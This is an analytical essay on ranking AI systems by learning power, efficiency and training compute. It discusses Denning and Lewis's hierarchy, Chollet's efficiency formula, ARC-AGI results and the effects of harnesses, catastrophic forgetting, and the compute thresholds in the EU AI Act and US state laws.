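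L(M) is therefore usually smaller than the set of functions that a machine could represent. Denning and Lewis say that all the machines in their hierarchy are "Turing complete", meaning they could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. This can't be true of an FM radio. Goldblum and colleagues say that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, aren't Turing complete either, because they can take in only a limited amount of text. If all the machines were Turing complete, the levels could differ only in how quickly their machines learn and how much data they need, and the budget would matter even more.

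### Do the training methods line up?

For the hierarchy to hold, each training method must also bring more learning power than the one below it. Reinforcement learning, at level 5, seems to cover supervised learning, at level 2, because we can turn any supervised task into a game with a single move. For example, the machine receives a photograph, chooses a name for it, and scores 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best strategy names the most photographs correctly, so a reinforcement learner could in principle learn any task of this kind.

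Learning through the game might take much longer, however, because the machine finds out only whether its guess was right, while in supervised learning it sees the right name straight away. If there are 1,000 equally likely names for one face, a machine playing the game needs about 500 guesses on average to find the right one. If training is limited to just enough for supervised learning, level 2 machines could learn tasks that level 5 machines could not.

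Many machines also use more than one method. Denning and Lewis put ChatGPT at level 4, then mention under level 5 that reinforcement learning makes the final adjustments to its weights. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune a chatbot on examples of good answers, which is supervised learning. Pretraining is hard to classify because nobody labels the text, which suggests unsupervised learning, but the model learns to predict each word from the words before it, and the text supplies the right answer. Landgrebe and Smith call supervised learning the tool behind all large language models. ChatGPT could therefore belong at level 2, 3, 4 or 5.

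Other examples fit their levels poorly. Denning and Lewis discuss AlphaFold under reinforcement learning, but this DeepMind program, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned mainly from shapes that biologists had already worked out. They put Arthur Samuel's 1952 checkers program among the rule-based systems at level 1, though they call it "self-improving".

In-context learning is even harder to place. A language model can get better at a task from examples or feedback in its current input, without any change to its weights. Goldblum and colleagues gave versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, number sequences generated by simple formulas. For instance, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i counts up from zero. As the models saw more of a sequence, they assigned higher probability to the numbers that followed, and the larger versions improved faster.

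A prompt can contain labeled examples, unlabeled items to sort into groups, or reports of which attempts worked. These resemble the data used in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, but one trained model can take in all three. Learning from prompts also makes it unclear what M is in L(M). L(M) includes whatever months of training could teach if M is the network together with its training procedure, but only what a prompt can teach if M is the finished model with its weights fixed. Denning and Lewis's levels describe the training procedure, but most people use only the finished model.

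Denning and Lewis have a partial answer, since they accepted in their reply to Perkins that the levels overlap. If we rank each machine by the highest level it fits, ChatGPT would join AlphaZero at level 5, along with nearly every other current chatbot. Level 4 would then contain mostly models that have only been pretrained, which few people use directly.

But this works only if the levels are nested, and overlap doesn't guarantee that. X and Y also overlap, because both can learn b, but that doesn't tell us which ranks higher. At level 5, ChatGPT and AlphaZero would count as equal in learning power, although AlphaZero could never learn to hold a conversation. Denning and Lewis's original purpose was to decide when to trust a machine. Listing all of a machine's methods would serve that purpose better than naming only the highest, because each method can go wrong in its own way.

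### Is human intelligence computable?

In 2019 Denning and Lewis drew a much bigger conclusion from their hierarchy, that "human intelligence is not computable". By 2024 they called this only an "intriguing possibility". Their argument in American Scientist has roughly three premises:

1. No machine built so far has any intelligence, and none works at the creative or aspirational levels.
2. AI is improving at the lower levels, but this is not bringing it closer to those two.
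3. Human intelligence depends on the body and on social life, so software alone is not enough to produce it.

The hierarchy can't establish that no machine is intelligent, because Denning and Lewis designed it to avoid any definition of intelligence. Their claim about creativity is also out of date. In December 2023 Google DeepMind reported in Nature that FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that checks its suggestions, had improved on the best known solutions to an old problem in pure mathematics. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

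Even if no machine had ever been creative, that would not prove that none could be. A function is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input. To prove that a function is not computable, we have to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, so failed attempts to find one are not enough. Alan Turing's work led to the best-known proof of this kind, for the halting problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H solved this problem. We could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

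In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of human thought is not computable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI can't match people, not that it will.

Denning has made a different kind of argument for decades. *Is Thinking Computable?* (Denning, 1990) suggested that people have insights before they can put them into words, whereas machines, "which are programmed inside language", can't act outside it. Denning also predicted that within fifty years many machines would do things that people in 1990 associated with thinking, but that people would still see them as only machines because their idea of thinking would have shifted. That may well be happening, but if people redefine thinking whenever a machine succeeds, we can't infer anything about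 the limits of computation from machines never qualifying as thinking.

Denning's 2026 book *Turing's Mistake* now centers on the argument about words. According to Taylor & Francis's announcement of the book, he argues that a computer can process only what someone can encode in a physical form, and that nobody can encode much of human knowledge because it is tacit, which means people have it but can't express it in words or symbols. He lists five areas of such knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. His evidence includes Cyc, a project that collected 25 million common-sense entries over 40 years without making expert systems as good as experts. He also points out that a great violinist can't tell a beginner how to play beautifully.

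Cyc is good evidence that people can't write down all their knowledge as statements, but a learning machine doesn't need them to. Nobody can fully explain how they recognize a face, yet neural networks learn to do it from labeled photographs, and face recognition is Denning and Lewis's example of level 2. According to a column on tacit knowledge in Communications of the ACM, most of machine learning's successes in perception came in tasks that people can do but can't fully explain. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Denning and Lewis cite in support, made the same mistake about driving. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls Dreyfus's claim that computers could never drive cars because driving depends on skills that people can't spell out as instructions. Denning and Lewis's 2019 article lists driving among the things that machines had learned to do.

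Denning also accepts that neural networks form their own tacit knowledge, which people can't read. If so, a machine can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words, and he needs another reason to think it couldn't hold human tacit knowledge. His remaining point is that a robot without a biological body can't grasp how a musician feels. That may be true, but learning power is about tasks, and a robot might learn to play the violin well without feeling anything.

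Landgrebe and Smith argue on mathematical grounds that AI with general human intelligence is impossible. Their central idea is that of a non-ergodic process, in which the average over many cases differs from what happens in a single case over time. They illustrate it with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% a round. They believe that human behavior and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a much more complicated way, so past data never represent the situations a machine will meet later.

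Landgrebe and Smith are right that this would undermine the usual guarantees. PAC learning, for example, assumes that the training examples and the later cases come from the same source. But a machine may still succeed without a guarantee. They also accept that the brain is a physical system. They claim that nobody can ever obtain the right equations and starting conditions for it, but not that its behavior would be uncomputable if someone did. This is a claim about what people can find out rather than what machines can compute. To prove impossibility, they would have to show that no training method could find a good enough approximation without the equations.

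## How efficiently a machine learns, and whether the learning lasts

L(M), the set of tasks that a machine can learn on a given budget, either includes a task or doesn't. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead measures learning by degree. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, so a machine ranks higher if it gains more new skill from the same knowledge and practice.

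### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of learning ability, because developers can produce as much of it as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. Deep Blue's programmers built in knowledge of chess, while DeepMind had AlphaZero play millions of games against itself. A person who reached a similar standard after a few thousand games would have learned far more from each game.

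He also distinguishes the program that learns from the program that results. For a game-playing network, he calls the training algorithm the "intelligent system" and the finished network a "skill program". However well the network plays, its skill is only a product of intelligence. By this distinction, the M in L(M) is the learner together with its training procedure, not the network with its weights fixed.

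### The formula

For a single task, the core of Chollet's formula is:

efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond what the training examples require. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

Suppose a task has a difficulty of 10, and two machines both start with priors of 2 and reach the same skill. One needs 8 units of experience and the other needs 98. The first machine's efficiency is 10 / (2 + 8) = 1.0 and the second's is 10 / (2 + 98) = 0.1. Replacing 90 units of the second machine's experience with built-in knowledge wouldn't raise its score. It would still get 10 / (92 + 8) = 0.1 at best, and probably less, since knowing more at the start also makes the task less difficult.

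Chollet's exact definitions use Kolmogorov complexity. H(S) is the length of S, the shortest program that solves the task well enough. The program may be shorter if it can use other information that doesn't count toward its length.

- Priors are the fraction of H(S) that the starting system saves.
- Experience is the total, over all the steps of training, of how much each new piece of data could shorten what is still missing, divided by H(S).
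- Generalization difficulty is the fraction of H(S) still missing when the program can draw on both the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

For example, suppose S is 1,000 bits long. If the starting system saves 200 bits, priors are 0.2. If the training data supply another 500, experience is 0.5, and if 300 are still missing, difficulty is 0.3. The efficiency is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A slower learner might have to see the same 500 bits three times before it absorbs them. Chollet counts the information each time, so its experience is 1.5 and its efficiency falls to 0.3 / 1.7, or about 0.18.

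The full formula averages over a range of tasks, which he calls the scope:

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here GD is difficulty, P is priors, E is experience, θ is the level of skill required, and ω is how much we value that skill. C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of training situations and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that get the machine to the required skill level, so a machine that often fails to learn scores lower.

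A formula that gives every machine a number can rank machines that nobody could otherwise rank against each other, but the ranking depends on ω and on the scope. Suppose one machine has an efficiency of 1.0 at board games and 0.2 at languages, and another has 0.3 and 0.8. With equal weights, the first machine leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If languages count double, the second leads by 0.63 to 0.47.

Chollet accepts this, calling the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". He recommends using tasks that people can learn, and comparing two machines only if both can learn all the tasks in the scope to the same standard. AutoClass and AlphaZero don't meet that condition, so we still can't rank them by measuring learning by degree.

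### What nobody can measure

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Researchers can find a short program that solves a task, but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. Since difficulty, priors and experience all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, nobody can work out the formula for a real machine. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and suggests comparing only systems with similar priors.

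That condition is hard to meet for language models. The useful information in a model's pretraining text counts as experience if the learner is the untrained network, and as priors if the learner is the finished model. The formula adds the two, which limits how much this choice matters, but nobody knows how large the total is. The amount of text is a poor guide, because a trillion words of legal documents may contain almost nothing relevant to a puzzle about colored squares, while a few thousand similar puzzles may contain most of the solution.

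*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim more than that, and offers his definition as a useful guide for research rather than the one true definition. For ranking machines, the missing measurements are a more serious problem than doubts about the definition.

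### Puzzles that limit priors and practice

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), holds priors and experience roughly constant so that only skill is left to measure. It consists of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or picking the most common shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

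The puzzles limit experience by giving only a few examples, and limit priors by relying only on "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. This knowledge covers objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, so test-takers don't need language or facts about the world. Every puzzle is different, and some are secret. Two people who tried the secret ones scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

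However, the score is only the share of puzzles solved. In 2019 Chollet listed among the test's weaknesses that he had not measured how hard it was to generalize to each puzzle, or shown that success on the test predicts success at anything else.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs yearly competitions on the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the newest test, recounts the early results. In 2020 the best program solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best score was 53.5%, with help from test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format, but its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. The winning score on it was 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,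 2026), a news article.

Developers had meanwhile found a way to train models in this kind of skill too, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes. A model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles resemble ones that the model has already practiced. The foundation believes that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. It points out that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly assumed that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, although its prompt mentioned neither the test nor the color code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that data.

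Some researchers have tried to do well with very little data instead. CompressARC, which won a prize in the 2025 competition, has no pretraining and trains on one puzzle at a time. ARC Prize reports that it scores about 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, mostly to find out how far current methods can go on about a thousand puzzles. GPT-6.2 is by far the most skilled of the three, scoring 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but CompressARC could easily be the more efficient learner, since it started with almost nothing. Chollet's rule for fair comparisons doesn't settle which of the two learns more efficiently, because CompressARC never reaches GPT-6.2's level of skill.

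Built-in knowledge can also replace practice. AlexNot, which has no neural network, gets its core knowledge from pattern-matchers that its designers wrote by hand. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Chollet would not object to this built-in knowledge, since he thinks general AI should have the same core knowledge as people.

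### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. Each game has several levels, which get harder and build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes 100 actions when people take 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

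The number of actions is a reasonable measure of experience, because each action brings one new observation. But the final score combines efficiency with how far the AI gets. An AI that finishes only the first two of five levels, as efficiently as people do, scores 3/15, or 20%. An AI that finishes all five but takes about 2.2 times as many actions as people do gets the same score.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The AI has to match the median number of actions among only the players who completed the level. An ordinary person who played every game would therefore score well below 100%.

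The table gives ARC-AGI-3 scores for the foundation's standard setup and, where available, for an adapted one.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
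| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Fable 5.2's 79% comes from a November review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Faisal gives 81.2% for the same setup in December.

GPT-6 Astra finished the games efficiently. In the adapted setup, at maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Once the best models work out how a game functions, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even once it could solve the games.

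The score counts only actions, though, with no limit on how long a model can think between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so people were still roughly 27 times as efficient per dollar. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions computing, time, energy and risk as other factors that a measure of efficiency could include, and each could rank people and machines differently.

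ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't measure anything that happens before the first move, including training. The foundation kept most of the games secret and made them unlike the public ones, but it can't control what companies train on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Both could be true, because practicing many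 small games may make a model better at learning new games, but mainly similar ones.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games because the harness, the software around the model, was different. In the standard harness, the model chooses what to write in its notes, and only the notes carry over from one move to the next. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes older parts of a long session when it runs out of room.

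OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material roughly tripled the score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

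The standard harness therefore tests both how well a model can work out a game and how well it can write notes for itself. Most of the apparent difference in GPT-6 Astra's learning ability between levels of reasoning effort disappeared once the model could remember what it had been doing. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In the adapted harness, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

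The adapted harness allows a fairer comparison between models and people, because the human testers didn't have to reconstruct their thoughts from notes before every move. The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so it is better for comparing models with each other. ARC Prize now reports both scores and says that the harnesses are suited to different questions.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, has GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It doesn't name the harness, but its scores for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon match those from the adapted harness.

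A harness can also contain part of the solution, so that the people who wrote it supply some of the skill. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, aren't specific to games. The paper predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products, which makes it harder to distinguish the model from the harness.

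ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score is not "proof of achieving AGI". Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4 and plans to release it in early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

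Even so, part of the foundation's assessment of current AI is now out of date. *ARC-AGI-3* attributed the low scores at launch partly to weaknesses in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning efficiently under uncertainty. Six months later, a model was learning unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people needed. The foundation also wrote that AI was far from adapting efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations, a claim that small games with fixed rules can't test.

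### Context, notes and weights

An agent can learn a game without learning anything that will help it later. Chollet's formula also leaves out whether learning carries over from one task to the next. For simplicity, he assumes that the learner starts each new task with only its built-in priors, though he says the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime. A system could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 even if nothing it learned in one game helped it with the next.

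AI systems can store what they learn in three places.

| Where it is stored | What changes | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| The context | The text or other input that the model is working with | Until the session ends or the material drops out |
| Notes and other files | Records that the model can reread, search or run | Until someone deletes them |
| The weights | The network itself | Until further training overwrites it |

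In-context learning is the quickest form of learning, because the model can use a new fact as soon as it appears. But a few hundred frames from an ARC-AGI-3 game can fill the context, so an agent that tries to keep every frame soon has to drop the earliest ones.

An agent can get around this limit by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 competition that relied almost completely on notes. The agent tried short series of actions to test its ideas about a game, then recorded the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. GPT-6 Astra went further when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game, it wrote separate programs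 to find routes, handle combat and predict where the guards would go.

People can read, correct or delete an agent's notes, or copy them to another agent, none of which is easy with weights. But an agent can only note down what it can put into words or code, a point that is a more modest version of Denning's argument about tacit knowledge. Notes work well for recording that a red block stops a blue one, but poorly for recording how to recognize a face, which a network usually has to learn by changing its weights.

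Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the learning lasts, either. Test-time training changes them for one set of puzzles, and the developers can then throw the changed copy away. A file of notes can last for years. Learning lasts if the system keeps it and can use it in later tasks, whether it is stored in weights or in notes.

When developers keep adding knowledge to a network's weights, the network tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Each fact or skill depends on many weights that also support other facts and skills. Training on new material changes whichever weights reduce the errors on that material, and nothing protects the old abilities unless the developers also include old examples.

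Jessy Lin and colleagues measured forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on an unrelated set of questions fell by 89%. When they trained only a small add-on to the network, the score fell by 71%. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the few most specific to the new facts. The model learned the facts just as well, and its score on the unrelated questions fell by only 11%. This suggests that forgetting comes largely from how developers update networks and is not inevitable, although facts are easier to keep separate than skills.

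A model can also train on its notes, which changes its weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write notes on it, train on them, and then answer questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning had taught it to write more useful notes. But as it studied more passages one after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

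Some deployed products already learn continually. In September 2025 the software company Cursor described how it trained the model that suggests code as programmers type. It released new versions throughout the day, recorded which suggestions people accepted, and used reinforcement learning to update the weights. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is lasting learning if the system includes Cursor's engineers and training computers. But the model learns what programmers in general will accept. Unlike a new employee, it doesn't gradually get to know one person's project, and the copy a programmer is using doesn't change until the next version arrives.

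### How much data people need

People seem to need far less data than AI. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on realistic amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times the child's total.

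This comparison favors people because Llama 3 was learning much more than a 13-year-old knows, including programming, law and dozens of languages. The gap can be much smaller on a narrower task. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best model trained on 100 million words did better on the contest's language tests than some models trained on trillions.

Children also learn from much more than words. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain roughly 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model, so by this count children need more data than the models do.

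But a count of bytes is a poor measure of experience in Chollet's sense. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and little of it is relevant to grammar. Blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't account for most of the difference in language learning. Any knowledge that evolution has built into the brain would count as priors, but Chollet thinks that DNA could pass on only a limited amount of it, and that people share most of it with other animals. If so, people are much more efficient learners of language than current models, though nobody can yet say by how much.

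The ARC-AGI-3 result seems to conflict with this, since GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people. The two results are compatible because they measure learning from different starting points. Astra learns a small game efficiently after an enormous amount of training, but an untrained network would be hopeless at it. Astra could therefore rank above people on these games if the ranking compares finished models, but below them if it counts all learning from birth or from random weights.

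### Learning ability or present skill

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued that learning ability is important in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models generalize much worse than people, and compared them to students of competitive programming. One student practices for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while another practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that AI models were like the first, only more so. Chollet similarly argued that enough training data can make a system highly skilled at a task even if it generalizes poorly. A model's test scores can therefore greatly overstate how well it will do at work that its developers didn't prepare it for.

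Sutskever also questioned whether a superintelligence should be able to do every job from the start. He described a mind like a very bright and eager teenager, which could learn any job and would pick up particular ones after its release. Such a system might rank below the chatbots of 2025 on a scale of present skill, though it would rank far above them on a scale of learning ability.

One objection to ranking AI systems by how efficiently they learn is that a system affects the world through what it can do. A hospital choosing software to read scans needs to know the software's error rate, and has little reason to care whether it learned from a thousand scans or a billion. Inefficient training also matters less for AI than for people, because developers can copy a trained model. If a company trains a model on 11 trillion words and runs a million copies, that is 11 million words per copy,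 well below what a child hears.

Copying doesn't help with knowledge that didn't exist during training or that only one workplace has, such as why a company's old billing system fails on the last day of the month. An AI system has to learn this on the job. If the knowledge is easy to write down, the system can get it from its context or from notes, so the lack of lasting changes to its weights may matter less than Sutskever's comparison suggests. The lack matters more for skills that take months of practice and feedback, which people rarely rely on notes for.

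The same claim can also pass on one scale and fail on the other. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that AI had already become AGI because it outperformed educated adults on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a definition based on performance and failed under one based on acquiring skills. The evidence for the failure included the 24% score on ARC-AGI-2, which is now badly out of date. But the definitions measure different things, so they could again give different results for a newer system.

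Suppose one system can do 1,000 kinds of task and never learns another, while a second can do 100 and learns 50 more each month. The first can do more for 18 months, after which the second overtakes it. The first is therefore the better choice for someone buying software for this year, while the second matters more to someone forecasting the next decade.

Lasting learning also makes levels harder to assign. A test result remains valid as long as the system's weights and notes stay the same after its release and people use it in the same way, but if the system keeps learning, the result describes only the system as it was when tested. The second system would have passed a test for 100 kinds of task on the day of its release, and a year later it could do 700.

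## Ranking by computing resources

A developer can count the computing that went into a system without testing what the system can do. The count is a single number, so it can rank any two systems, and several laws use such counts to decide which models need extra checks. Denning and Lewis reject computing power as a basis for ranking, but the term has two meanings, and only the amount of computing that went into a system is relevant to those laws.

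### Two meanings of computing power

Computing power can mean the range of functions that a machine can compute at all, and theorists rank types of machine by this range. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but it can't check that brackets match at every possible depth, because it would have to keep count of how many are still open. A machine with a stack, a memory that it can reach only from the top, can do both. A Turing machine, which can read and write anywhere on an unlimited tape, can do both and much more. Mathematicians have proved that each type can do everything the previous one can and more, but nobody has proved this for Denning and Lewis's levels.

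But this hierarchy can't separate AI systems, because ordinary computers with enough storage are all at the top. Denning and Lewis make a similar point in Communications of the ACM when they call all their machines Turing complete.

Computing power can mean the amount of calculation as well as its speed. Denning and Lewis's example of a supercomputer that is fast but not intelligent is a good argument against ranking machines by speed. But AI laws count the total operations used to train a model, and a slow computer could reach the same total by running for longer. These laws are based on the idea that, among models built in similar ways, those with more training tend to be more capable, so a fast computer that has never trained a model isn't a counterexample.

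### Counting the operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting a token takes two, because the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. Working backward to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error takes about four more.

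For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's published figure.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and by the operations each chip actually performs per second. For example, 10,000 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 26 days to perform 9 × 10^24 operations. An inspector could use one method to check the other.

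Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting every parameter would give 6.0 × 10^25, about 18 times as many.

### Compute thresholds in law

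The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. The figure was unchanged in December 2026, according to 机器之心's Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

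The example model, at 9 × 10^24, is just below the EU threshold. With 18 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would be above the threshold, at 1.08 × 10^25.

Compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. Developers have to plan for it before training starts, so regulators can act before there is a model to test. Large training runs are also hard to hide. At the rate above, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 chips more than nine months.

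For years, compute was also a good guide to capability. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models' errors in predicting text fell smoothly as compute grew. Ten times the compute cut their measure of error by about 11%. At that rate, the 20% more compute that takes the example model over the EU threshold would reduce its error by only about 1%. Like any threshold on a continuous scale, the EU threshold therefore separates some nearly identical models.

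The next table compares training compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks. The compute figures come from the formula, and the scores come from *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 91 |
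| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 96 |
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 106 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 109 |
| PaLM (540B) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 115 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 131 |

The first five models are in the same order by compute and by score, though the error ranges for these older models are wide. But Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 16 points higher than PaLM with about a third of the compute, a difference well outside the error ranges.

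### Why the same compute buys more each year

Part of the reason for Phi-4's score is that it came out more than two years after PaLM. Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, which reduce the compute they need for a given level of capability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, and they disagree about how fast it is:

- From 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed fell about threefold a year, according to an earlier paper that MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarizes.
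- Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold a year.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the fall is several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.
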